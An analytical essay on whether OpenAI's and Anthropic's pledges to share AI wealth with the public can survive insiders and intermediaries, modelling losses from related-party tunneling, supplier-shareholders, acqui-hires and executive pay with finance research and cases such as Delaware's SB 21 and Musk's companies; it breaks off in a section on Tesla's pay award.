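# Can AI Developers' Promises to Share Benefits Survive Insiders and Intermediaries?

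## What AI developers have promised, and the steps between revenue and the public

Several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised that the public will share in the wealth and other benefits it brings. The two best known are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written the long-term benefit of humanity into its legal purpose. Both now run very large businesses. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the shares it sold in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

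Many people and organizations could take some of a company's revenue before it reaches the people the company has promised to help. Some are insiders, who can influence the company's decisions from within and gain from them, such as founders, executives, directors, controlling shareholders and employees with shares. Others are intermediaries, who handle value on its way to the public, such as suppliers, fund managers, foundations, grantees and local authorities. Most of them do necessary work and expect ordinary payment for it. But a promise to humanity does not settle how much each of them may take, or whether anyone has both the power and a reason to object.

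### Money, control and access

The simplest kind of promise is a claim on money. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns shares in the company that sells ChatGPT, so its wealth rises with the company's. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the shares were worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI.

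A claim on control gives someone other than the investors a say in what the company does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic explained in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company directly, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and so cannot charge it for the harm it does. The trust brings in no money for anyone, but it affects where money goes because directors decide what the company spends and whom it pays.

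The remaining kind is access to the technology itself. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT for free because, according to its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company wants truly general AI to reach as many people as possible. Access has a clear advantage over money because it doesn't have to pass through a foundation or grantee. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a tenancy agreement benefits at once. But the company decides how good the free version is and how much people may use it, so the promise depends on the intentions of whoever controls the company.

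Promises also differ in how easily the company can rewrite them. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", with the company's 2026 principles, which omit that line. Altman said the company expects to update its positions and promised to be transparent about when, how and why. Shares that a foundation already holds are harder to take back than a sentence on a website. Many pledges combine firm commitments with optional ones. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board decide whether to add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value.

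### Who owns a company and who decides for it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter was a statement of principles. In company law, a charter is instead the founding document that a company files with the state, which fixes its purpose, the classes of shares it may issue and the votes that go with each. Shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter. The directors together form the board, which chooses the chief executive and oversees the business. They owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf, and shareholders can sue them for breaking it. As Anthropic pointed out, only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. A mission statement that promises to benefit humanity does not give the public any of these rights.

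Lawyers disagree about how tightly the duty binds directors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that it binds them tightly, citing Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had distrusted Musk as the owner of a public forum, Gadinis says, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, thinks the worry is largely overstated, since directors can put safety or ethics first wherever they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The two views are partly compatible, because directors can use that long-run defense for everyday decisions, but it is harder to use in a takeover, where shareholders who sell for cash won't share in any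 later gains. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI have both become public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests.

A nonprofit can earn money, hold investments and own a business, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose and may not hand it to the people who run it. Because it has no shareholders, no investors push it for more profit, but none are there to notice money going missing either. In the United States, that oversight falls mainly to state attorneys general, who enforce charities' duties on the public's behalf.

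Ownership of an ordinary company contains two things that people tend to run together. Cash-flow rights are the share of the profits or sale value that an owner is entitled to. Control rights are the power to elect directors or otherwise decide for the company. Where every share carries one vote, the two match. A charter can pull them apart, and Anthropic's does so thoroughly. It creates five classes of stock, of which four matter most here, as described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

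| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |

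Founders like such arrangements because they can raise money without giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with multiple classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that concentrated votes cause good returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

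When control is separated from cash-flow rights, an insider can profit at the other owners' expense. In a hypothetical case, an insider controls a company but holds only 10% of its cash-flow rights, and has it overpay another firm, which the insider owns outright, by $100. The insider loses $10 on the company's shares but gains $100 through the other firm. The remaining owners lose $90. If one of them is a foundation with a quarter of the shares, $25 of that loss comes out of money meant for the public.

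Mission-minded designs use the same split for the opposite purpose, giving votes to trustees who hold no shares and so gain nothing personally from higher profits. This may not be enough. Weiss argues that formal votes are only part of control, because investors and partners can pressure a board that needs their capital and computing power, and outside guardians usually know less about the product than the people building it.

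### The chain from revenue to people

With these terms in hand, the amount that reaches the public through a claim on money can be written as a product:

V × (1 − t) × (1 − p) × s × g × (1 − f)

- V is the value the company creates for its owners over some period, after it has paid fair prices for chips, electricity, labour and everything else.
- t is the fraction of V that leaves through related-party deals: transactions between the company and someone who controls or runs it, or another firm in which that person has an interest.
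- p is the fraction of the remainder that insiders receive in pay beyond what it would take to keep them.
- s is the share of what is then left that belongs to a body with a public purpose, such as a foundation.
- g is the part of that share which the body pays out.
- f is the fraction of the payments that intermediaries absorb or misdirect before they reach people.

Both t and p count only the excess. A company that buys chips from a firm its chairman owns loses nothing if it pays the price anyone else would charge. Excess pay is harder to judge, because nobody observes the salary at which a researcher would have left, and even very high pay may have been necessary to keep them.

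Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own its shares. Seven firms bought Anthropic stock privately alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Google, one of the five, holds 13.4% of the company. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and has now bought about $1 billion of stock. A shareholder that is also a supplier can profit as an owner, along with the other owners, or as a seller, at their expense. This is one reason Weiss doubts that limits on investors' returns do much to restrain them. These suppliers' shares carry no general vote, so they do not control Anthropic in the usual sense, though their contracts give them rights of their own. Zinner cautions that the existence of those rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on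 Anthropic.

Headlines usually report the share s. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the business and employees and investors with 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which leaves about 26% for the Foundation. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises far enough over 15 years. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), but the fund accounts for only 5 percentage points of that. The rest depends on pledges by founders and employees and on the company's matching of employees' gifts.

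EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. That puts g at about one dollar in four thousand, which is startlingly low. But the Foundation had taken its present form only two months before the year ended, and it would have to sell shares or borrow against them before it could give much away. Money a foundation keeps this year may also do more good in ten years. So g means little without a date, and Taylor gave none for the $25 billion.

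The last factor, f, depends on many organisations. In October 2026 the Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026), an average of about $307,000 each. Money counts towards f when it pays for something that helps nobody the fund was meant for, so a nonprofit's rent and salaries do not count if they produce the help.

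The following example uses invented round numbers and describes no real company. Each loss is modest.

| Step | Invented figure | Left, in $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value created | V = $100 billion | 100 |
| After related-party deals | t = 10% | 90 |
| After excess pay | p = 10% | 81 |
| Public-purpose body's share | s = 25% | 20.25 |
| Paid out | g = 80% | 16.2 |
| Reaches people | f = 20% | 12.96 |

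The public receives about $13 billion from a quarter stake in a $100 billion company, not the $25 billion people would expect. With the same losses, the body holding the stake would need to own 48% of the company to deliver the full $25 billion.

Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the total small. If the body in the example paid out 5% of its share instead of 80%, about $0.8 billion would reach people, however honest everyone else had been. The factors also affect one another. Weiss warns that unusual structures may make it harder for a company to attract the capital and talent it needs, which would reduce V. Raising s from 25% to 30% leaves the public better off only if V shrinks by less than a sixth. The formula leaves out free access, because its value goes directly to users without first becoming profit.

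Researchers have studied most of these leaks in other industries, usually one at a time. Work on controlling shareholders is relevant to t, and work on executive pay to p. The history of charities that became companies is relevant mainly to s, the record of foundation-owned companies to both s and g, and studies of aid and grant-making to f. This evidence can show what people have done under a given legal design, but not that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic has done the same.

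The formula also covers a single period, while the promises concern decades. A board that pays fair prices today can have different members in five years, and a later majority of shareholders may want the foundation's share for itself. A mission lock is any legal arrangement meant to stop later owners or managers from abandoning the company's public purpose, and it has to protect all the factors every year. Small annual risks add up here too. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody would undo the arrangement (again an invented figure), it would have only about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", which is also when someone is most likely to try to undo the lock. But a lock that nobody could change would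 also preserve its designers' mistakes. Anthropic gave that reason in 2023 for letting a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

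## Deals with related companies that move value out of a firm

The first loss on the way from a company's revenue to the public is t, the fraction of its value that leaves through related-party deals. Economists call this tunneling. Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer defined it in 2000 as the "transfer of resources out of a company to its controlling shareholder". *Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) also includes transfers to managers who do not control the company. Much tunneling is legal. For example, a controller may follow every procedure and still have the company rent offices from a relative at twice the going rate.

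### Cash, assets and shares

Atanasov and colleagues compare a company to a grove of apple trees that grow better together than apart. In cash-flow tunneling, the insider steals some of this year's apples, for instance by selling the company supplies at an inflated price. The trees survive, so the insider can do it again next year. In asset tunneling, the insider steals trees, for instance by having the company sell a patent or a division to the insider's other firm for too little. What remains may then earn less. The company can also pay too much for a business the insider owns, which *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, by Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, treats as a separate type. In equity tunneling, the insider takes a claim to the grove itself. The company might issue new shares to the insider below their value, or the insider might force small shareholders to sell cheaply, which lawyers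 call a freezeout.

These deals would affect a foundation that owns part of an AI developer in different ways. Overpaying for computing capacity would reduce the developer's profits in the year of the purchase. Selling the rights to its best model too cheaply would reduce profits for as long as the model had value. Selling cheap shares to a supplier would leave profits unchanged but shrink the foundation's share of them, so s would fall instead of V. This last loss is also the hardest to spot, because equity tunneling often does not appear in a firm's financial statements.

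Insiders who are prevented from taking value out of a firm in one way may switch to another. In 2002 Bulgaria tightened its rules on new share issues and freezeouts. *How Does Law Affect Finance* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2006) found that the prices controllers offered in freezeouts quadrupled relative to the firms' sales after the change, and that market values rose sharply at the firms most exposed to equity tunneling. But returns on assets fell at those firms, which suggests that their controllers had begun taking more of the cash flow instead.

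### How much a controller will take

The standard model comes from La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2001), in *Investor protection and corporate valuation*. One person controls a company and owns a fraction a of its cash-flow rights. The controller diverts a share s of the profits and pays out the rest as dividends. Diverting is costly, because it takes lawyers, intermediary companies and legal risk, and each extra dollar costs more to divert than the one before. In the version that is easiest to solve, the cost per dollar of profit is (k/2)s², where a higher k means that the law protects other shareholders better. For each dollar of profit the controller ends up with

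a(1 − s) + s − (k/2)s²

The first term is the controller's part of the dividends, the second is the diverted money, and the third is the cost of diverting it. If the controller diverts one more cent, the gain is that cent, less the fraction a of it that would have come back as dividends anyway, less an extra cost of ks. It pays to go on until the net gain and the extra cost are equal, at 1 − a = ks. So the controller chooses

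s = (1 − a)/k

Suppose k is 10 and the company makes $10 billion in profit. The table compares a controller who owns half the cash-flow rights with one who owns a twentieth.

| | a = 50% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit diverted | 5% | 9.5% |
| Amount diverted | $500 million | $950 million |
| Cost of diverting it | $125 million | $451 million |
| Dividends the controller gives up | $250 million | $48 million |
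| Controller's net gain | $125 million | $451 million |
| Other owners' loss | $250 million | $903 million |
| Part of that loss borne by a foundation with 25% | $125 million | $238 million |

The controller with a 5% stake takes almost twice as much as the one with a 50% stake, and the other owners lose more than three and a half times as much. The 50% owner pays for half of every diverted dollar, so theft stops being worthwhile sooner. Better law, which raises k, can also reduce theft. If k were 20, the 5% owner would take 4.75%, slightly less than the 50% owner takes when k is 10. If k were only 2, the two would take 47.5% and 25%, so the controller's stake matters most where the law is weak.

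The controller's whole stake counts, including ordinary shares. The founders of Anthropic control half the general vote through a share with no claim on profits, but they own ordinary shares too, so their a is not zero. The model also assumes that the controller has somewhere to put the money. A trustee who owns no supplier and has no relatives on the payroll gains nothing by overpaying suppliers or staff, even though the formula treats trustees with no profit share as the worst possible controllers because their a is zero. The danger arises when someone controls the company, has a small stake in it and has a large stake in something it buys from or sells to.

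La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, each with a shareholder who controlled more than 10% of the votes. They found that firms had higher market values relative to their assets where the law protected small shareholders better and where controlling shareholders owned more of the cash-flow rights. These results fit the model but don't prove it, because founders may keep bigger stakes in better firms.

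Controllers also have reasons for restraint that the formula leaves out. Atanasov and colleagues list reputation, pressure from other shareholders, transparency and an active stock market. A founder who wants to sell more shares next year will get a lower price if buyers expect the founder to divert part of the profits. This deterrent is weaker for a founder who has finished raising money.

### What researchers found in India and China

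*Ferreting Out Tunneling*, by Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, avoids the problem of comparing good firms with bad ones. It studies Indian business groups, in which one family controls several separately traded companies but owns a much larger share of some than of others. When an industry has a good year, firms in it should earn more. If the family is tunneling, some of the extra profit should move from firms where its stake is small to firms where its stake is large.

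The study covers about 18,600 yearly observations of firms from 1989 to 1999, some 7,500 of them from firms in groups. It predicts each firm's profit from the average return of the other firms in its industry. When predicted profit rose by one rupee, independent firms earned 1.05 rupees more, while group firms earned only about 0.75 more. The shortfall was larger in firms whose directors owned less of the stock. Firms at the top of their group, where directors owned the most, earned the full extra rupee.

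When a group company's industry did well, other firms in the same group earned slightly more, but only if the directors had a small stake in that company. Bertrand and colleagues added up these gains and estimated that about 61% of the missing money reappeared elsewhere in the group. The rest may have gone to unlisted firms outside their data or been lost along the way. Most of the movement was in miscellaneous and one-off items, and they found no sign of it in ordinary operating profits. One company, Kalyani Steels, had put more than two-thirds of its net worth into other firms in its group and earned less than 1% on that investment.

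*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) takes account of how firms compete and concludes that Indian groups are not tunneling on average. A firm with heavy fixed costs or a different strategy may respond differently to a good year in its industry even if no one is taking money out of it. This is a serious objection to the 0.75 figure, but it is less clear why differences in strategy would make profits appear in the firms where the family owns more, unless strategy and ownership are related. Still, the average rate of tunneling in India is in dispute, and the 25% loss is not a sound forecast for other countries.

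*Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009) documents how controlling shareholders of Chinese listed companies took billions of yuan from hundreds of firms between 1996 and 2006 by having the firms lend them money. Such a loan looks harmless in the accounts because the company records the promised repayment as an asset, and the loss appears only when someone admits that the controller won't repay. In 2006 the Chinese regulator made board chairmen responsible for clearing up these loans, and the stock exchanges began publishing the borrowers' names and the amounts. The balances then fell significantly among firms already caught in fraud, but because the two measures came together, it's hard to know which did more.

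### Who has to approve a deal with a controller

No country finds it practical to ban all related-party deals, because many of them make sense. To compare what countries do instead, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, gave lawyers around the world the same invented case. A Mr. James owns 60% of a listed company, Buyer, and 90% of another, Seller. He proposes that Buyer purchase Seller's unused trucks for cash worth a tenth of Buyer's assets. If Buyer overpays by $100, James loses $60 through his shares in Buyer and gains $90 through his shares in Seller. Using the rules in force in May 2003, the lawyers described who would have to approve the purchase, what James would have to disclose, and how easily a small shareholder could sue afterwards.

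The researchers used the answers to score 72 countries from 0 to 1. Ecuador scored lowest, at 0.08, and Singapore highest, at 1.00. In Britain, which ranked third, the other shareholders had to approve the deal after reading an independent adviser's opinion, and James could not vote. In Italy, which ranked 35th, the directors with no interest in the deal decided on it, although they owed their seats to James.

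Countries whose laws scored higher on controlling self-dealing had larger stock markets, and buyers there paid a smaller premium for a controlling block of shares. That premium is a rough measure of what control is worth to someone who plans to use it. A large improvement in the rules on advance disclosure and approval (two standard deviations) was associated with a premium 9 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 11%. Fines and prison terms for insiders who had followed the required procedures made no detectable difference. The study scored laws as written, and countries with good rules on self-dealing tend to have other good institutions, so the rules themselves probably account for only part of the gap.

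The United States relied more on lawsuits than on advance approval. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated, the board could have approved the truck deal in 2003 with James taking part. But a shareholder could then have sued, and the directors would have had to prove that both the price and the way they reached the deal were entirely fair.

Companies can protect themselves by getting approval from people with no personal interest in the deal. An independent committee of directors can bargain with the controlling shareholder and refuse the deal. Its members see the company's private information, but the controller may have helped choose them, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that insiders can fool or co-opt independent directors. Companies can also hold a minority vote, which counts only shareholders without an interest in the deal. The controller doesn't choose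 these voters, but they know less than the committee and can only accept or reject the offer. In 2003 either step only shifted the burden of proof to the person suing. In 2014 Delaware's Supreme Court went further and allowed judges to defer to a controller's buyout if the controller had accepted both protections from the start. In 2024 it held that a controller also needed both to get the same deference for other kinds of deals.

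Delaware's legislature loosened these rules in March 2025 with SB 21. For most deals with a controller, one of the two protections is now enough to block a claim for damages. Only deals that take a company private still need both. The law also presumes that directors are disinterested if they meet a stock exchange's test of independence, and a shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally no longer counts as a controller. Its supporters wanted to stop companies from moving to other states, as Tesla had done the year before, and to reduce costly lawsuits over deals that did no harm. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, shareholders argued that the law took away the state business court's constitutional power to do justice between the parties, and that the legislature could not apply it to deals already made. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

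The change matters a good deal to a foundation with a large minority stake. If a controller owns 40% of a company, a foundation owns 25%, and the other shareholders must approve a deal, the foundation holds about 42% of the votes that count. The controller can now use committee approval instead of that vote, which lowers k in the model. If k fell from 10 to 8, the 5% owner in the table would divert about 11.9% of profits, and the foundation would lose roughly another $59 million a year. Nobody has measured the change in k, and SB 21 may have reduced it by much less or hardly at all.

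### Executives and founders on both sides of a deal

According to press reports that Weiss cites, OpenAI has done business or held talks with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a personal interest. These include Helion, a fusion energy startup that Altman chaired at the time, and the forum site Reddit, in which he was a minority shareholder. Altman reportedly stayed out of the talks with Helion. When OpenAI announced its deal with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed his stake and said its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid either company.

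Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. In the model, an executive with little or no equity has more incentive to move value out of the firm, because a bad bargain with a company in which the executive invests costs the executive little or nothing as an OpenAI shareholder. Many people nonetheless found Altman's statement reassuring, since an executive without shares has less reason to put profit ahead of safety. Protection against such bargains has to come from directors who know about every outside holding and decide without the executive present. OpenAI described this process for its Reddit deal, though outsiders cannot check the price.

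Elon Musk's companies provide a longer record, because he runs several at once and they deal with one another. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company, for about $2.6 billion in shares. Musk was the largest shareholder of both, with about 22% of each. Public documents disclosed his stakes, and most of the votes cast by other Tesla shareholders favored the deal, but the board did not set up an independent committee. Some shareholders sued, alleging that Musk had used Tesla to rescue a failing business. After a trial, a Delaware judge found in 2022 that Musk had been too involved in the process but that the price was fair, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023. Because Musk's stakes were equal, if Tesla had overpaid, he would have lost about as much on his Tesla shares as he gained on his SolarCity shares. His plausible motive was to avoid the embarrassment of a collapse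 and losses for the relatives who had founded SolarCity, and the simple formula includes neither.

The deals involving xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, are newer:

- In 2024 reporters obtained internal emails in which staff at the chipmaker Nvidia described Musk redirecting processors reserved for Tesla to X and xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to plug them in at the time. Tesla shareholders have sued in Delaware, alleging that by starting xAI Musk took an opportunity that belonged to Tesla.
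- In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk controlled both companies and announced the figures himself. Both were private, so the public had no vote and saw no independent valuation.
- In January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it would invest about $2 billion in xAI. It said that it was buying on the same terms as other investors. Tesla's shareholders had voted on the idea two months earlier in a vote that did not bind the board, with more in favor than against and many abstaining. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI the following month.

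Musk owned a much larger fraction of xAI than of Tesla, which is the kind of imbalance that creates a risk in the model. The fact that Tesla bought on the same terms as outside investors is good evidence that it didn't overpay, if those investors bargained hard and had no other business with Musk. Suing over the deal would be difficult because Tesla is now a Texas company, and its rules require anyone who sues on its behalf to hold 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

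### Suppliers that own shares

Large AI developers buy most of their computing capacity from a few firms, several of which also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the best-known case. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the two companies announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. The announcement did not give the percentage, which the press has usually reported as 20%.

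OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue before calculating profit. If a company takes in $100 and spends $90, a 20% revenue share turns its $10 profit into a $10 loss. A shareholder with 27%, like Microsoft, would otherwise have been entitled to only $2.70 of that profit. Whether the revenue share moves value out of OpenAI depends on what Microsoft gave in return. Microsoft supplied money and computing power when OpenAI had little else to offer, and a claim on revenue may have been a fair price. Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's directors approved the terms. Still, each dollar of revenue share reduces what the OpenAI Foundation's shares can earn.

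Chipmakers have made similar arrangements. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD disclosed that, instead of investing in OpenAI, it had given OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended on how many AMD chips OpenAI deployed and on AMD's share price.

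Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the whole sum on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. If the chipmaker could have sold those chips to another customer for $10 billion in cash, it gave up $10 billion for the shares, not $4 billion, and nobody lost anything. The AI company's other owners lose if it pays more for the chips than it would elsewhere, or if it sells the shares for less than they are worth. Overpaying for the chips would be cash-flow tunneling and underpricing the shares would be equity tunneling, but only if the chipmaker had enough influence to bring it about. There is no public evidence that any of these suppliers did so. When demand for chips is high, a supplier can get a good price without owning shares in the buyer.

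Weiss argues that these connections weaken any limit on shareholders' profits. A cap affects investors who want money and get it mainly through shares, but many AI investors have other aims. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups worldwide. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology or new demand for their own products. An investor with strategic aims may push a startup to release its models faster even if the investor's shares can earn nothing more.

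Weiss argues that a shareholder who supplies the company, even on ordinary market terms, has a reason to want it to buy more, and the profit from those sales lies outside the cap. So the cap would do little to restrain the investor even if an independent committee approved every contract at a fair price. I think Weiss is right about the investor's behavior, but a cap can still send money to the public if the shares do very well.

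### Paying for the staff and leaving the company

A company's most valuable assets may be its people, whom it does not own. Since 2024, large technology firms have used this to take over AI startups without buying them. The larger firm hires the founders and much of the staff and pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The startup then uses the fee to repay its investors. Weiss lists three reported cases: Microsoft with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

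In March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and several of their colleagues, but it didn't publish the price of its deal with the company. The press reported about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection's board and investors agreed to the deal, and the company continued with a new chief executive and a different business. Britain's competition authority later decided that the deal was a merger, but cleared it because it did not expect much harm to competition. No one has shown that Inflection's investors were cheated, and this may have been the best offer available to a startup running out of money.

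For a foundation or a mission-bound shareholder, the risk lies in how the buyer divides the payment. Suppose a foundation holds 25% of a company worth $10 billion. In an ordinary sale, the foundation would receive $2.5 billion. If the buyer instead pays $3 billion for a licence and $6 billion to the staff it hires, the buyer saves $1 billion, the staff do very well, and the foundation receives at most $750 million. The foundation also keeps its 25% stake, but in a company that has lost its researchers, each of whom had a right to leave.

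The threat of departures can have an effect even if no one leaves. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, although the board had the formal power to refuse. Delaware law gives shareholders a vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. But a licence that leaves the startup free to use its own technology, together with hundreds of separate job offers, may not count as such a sale.

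## Pay for executives and staff

Staff who can threaten to leave can also ask for more money, but only pay beyond what it would take to keep them counts towards p. Economists have two rival explanations for high pay at the top, and they imply very different values of p.

### Weak boards or scarce talent

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried set out the first account in *Pay without Performance* (2004). A board is supposed to bargain with the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but directors hold prestigious, well-paid, part-time seats, the chief executive often has a say in who keeps them, and the directors are mostly spending other people's money. Bebchuk and Fried think the main limit on pay is the prospect of public outrage, so companies like forms of pay that outsiders tend to miss, such as generous pensions. If they are right, p could be large.

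Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier put the case for competition in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model a better manager raises a company's value by a slightly larger percentage, and a percentage is worth more at a bigger company. The biggest company therefore outbids the others for the best manager, the next biggest hires the next best, and so on down. Pay comes out as

pay = constant × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (the company's own size)^(1/3)

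The one-third exponent on a company's own size comes from how pay varies among real companies. The exponents add up to one because the model assumes that a manager's effect grows in proportion to the company. In the model, a company eight times as large as another pays its manager twice as much, but if every company grows sixfold, pay also grows sixfold. Company size and pay both grew roughly sixfold in the United States between 1980 and 2003.

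The differences in talent behind high executive pay are tiny. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, which is $1.6 million at a company worth $10 billion and $160 million at one worth $1 trillion. If they are right, p may be close to zero even when pay is enormous.

Their model also shows how higher pay at some companies raises pay at others. If a tenth of companies decided to pay twice as much as their competitors, pay would double everywhere, and even a perfectly honest board would have to pay the new rate.

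### What the tests found

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether boards pay executives for luck. For example, an oil company's profits rise with the world oil price, which its chief executive can't influence. They estimated how much of a company's performance came from outside events, such as changes in oil prices, exchange rates or the fortunes of its industry, and measured how pay responded to that part alone. Pay rose about as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar.

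Defenders of the competition account can reasonably reply that when oil is expensive, a good oil executive is worth more to every oil company, so rival offers rise too. But Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. It's hard to see why large shareholders would matter so much if boards were only matching rival offers.

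Some companies have raised executives' pay by falsifying the grant dates of their stock options. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If a share sold for $20 three weeks ago and sells for $30 now, a company that grants a million options today but records the earlier date gives the recipients an immediate gain of $10 million. Researchers had noticed that share prices tended to fall just before reported grant dates and rise just after. In August 2002 US regulators began requiring companies to report grants within two business days, which left little time to choose a date in hindsight. Randall Heron and Erik Lie (2007) found that the pattern then became much weaker, and that most of what remained occurred between the grant date and the report. In a later paper they estimated that companies had backdated or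 otherwise manipulated 13.6% of option grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, and that 29% of companies had done it at least once. Scarce talent doesn't explain this, because a company paying a fair price would have no reason to lie about the date.

When share prices crashed, pay moved as the competition account predicts. Gabaix, Landier and Julien Sauvagnat (2014) found that large companies lost 17% of their value between 2007 and 2009 while chief executives' pay fell 28%, and that by 2011 value had risen 19% and pay 22%. Entrenched managers should have been able to resist the pay cut. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh (2010) added that the 25 best-paid hedge fund managers together probably earned more in 2004 than all the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, even though hedge fund clients can take their money elsewhere. But Carola Frydman and Raven Saks (2010), using data going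 back to 1936, found that executive pay hardly grew from the 1950s to the mid-1970s while companies grew a great deal, so company size can't be the whole explanation.

Both accounts seem partly true, in that competition sets a level of pay and weak boards raise it. The finding about large shareholders matters most for AI developers with a public mission. Those shareholders could refuse to overpay, and their own money was at stake. Directors chosen by a foundation or trust can also refuse, but they don't lose their own money if they overpay.

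### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

In January 2018, when Tesla was worth about $59 billion, its board agreed to pay Musk entirely in options, covering about 12% of its shares in twelve equal parts. Musk would earn the first if Tesla's value reached $100 billion and the company met a target for revenue or profit. Each further part required Tesla to gain another $50 billion in value and meet another target. All twelve could bring Musk $55.8 billion. In March, about 73% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Musk and his brother favored the award. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued in June.

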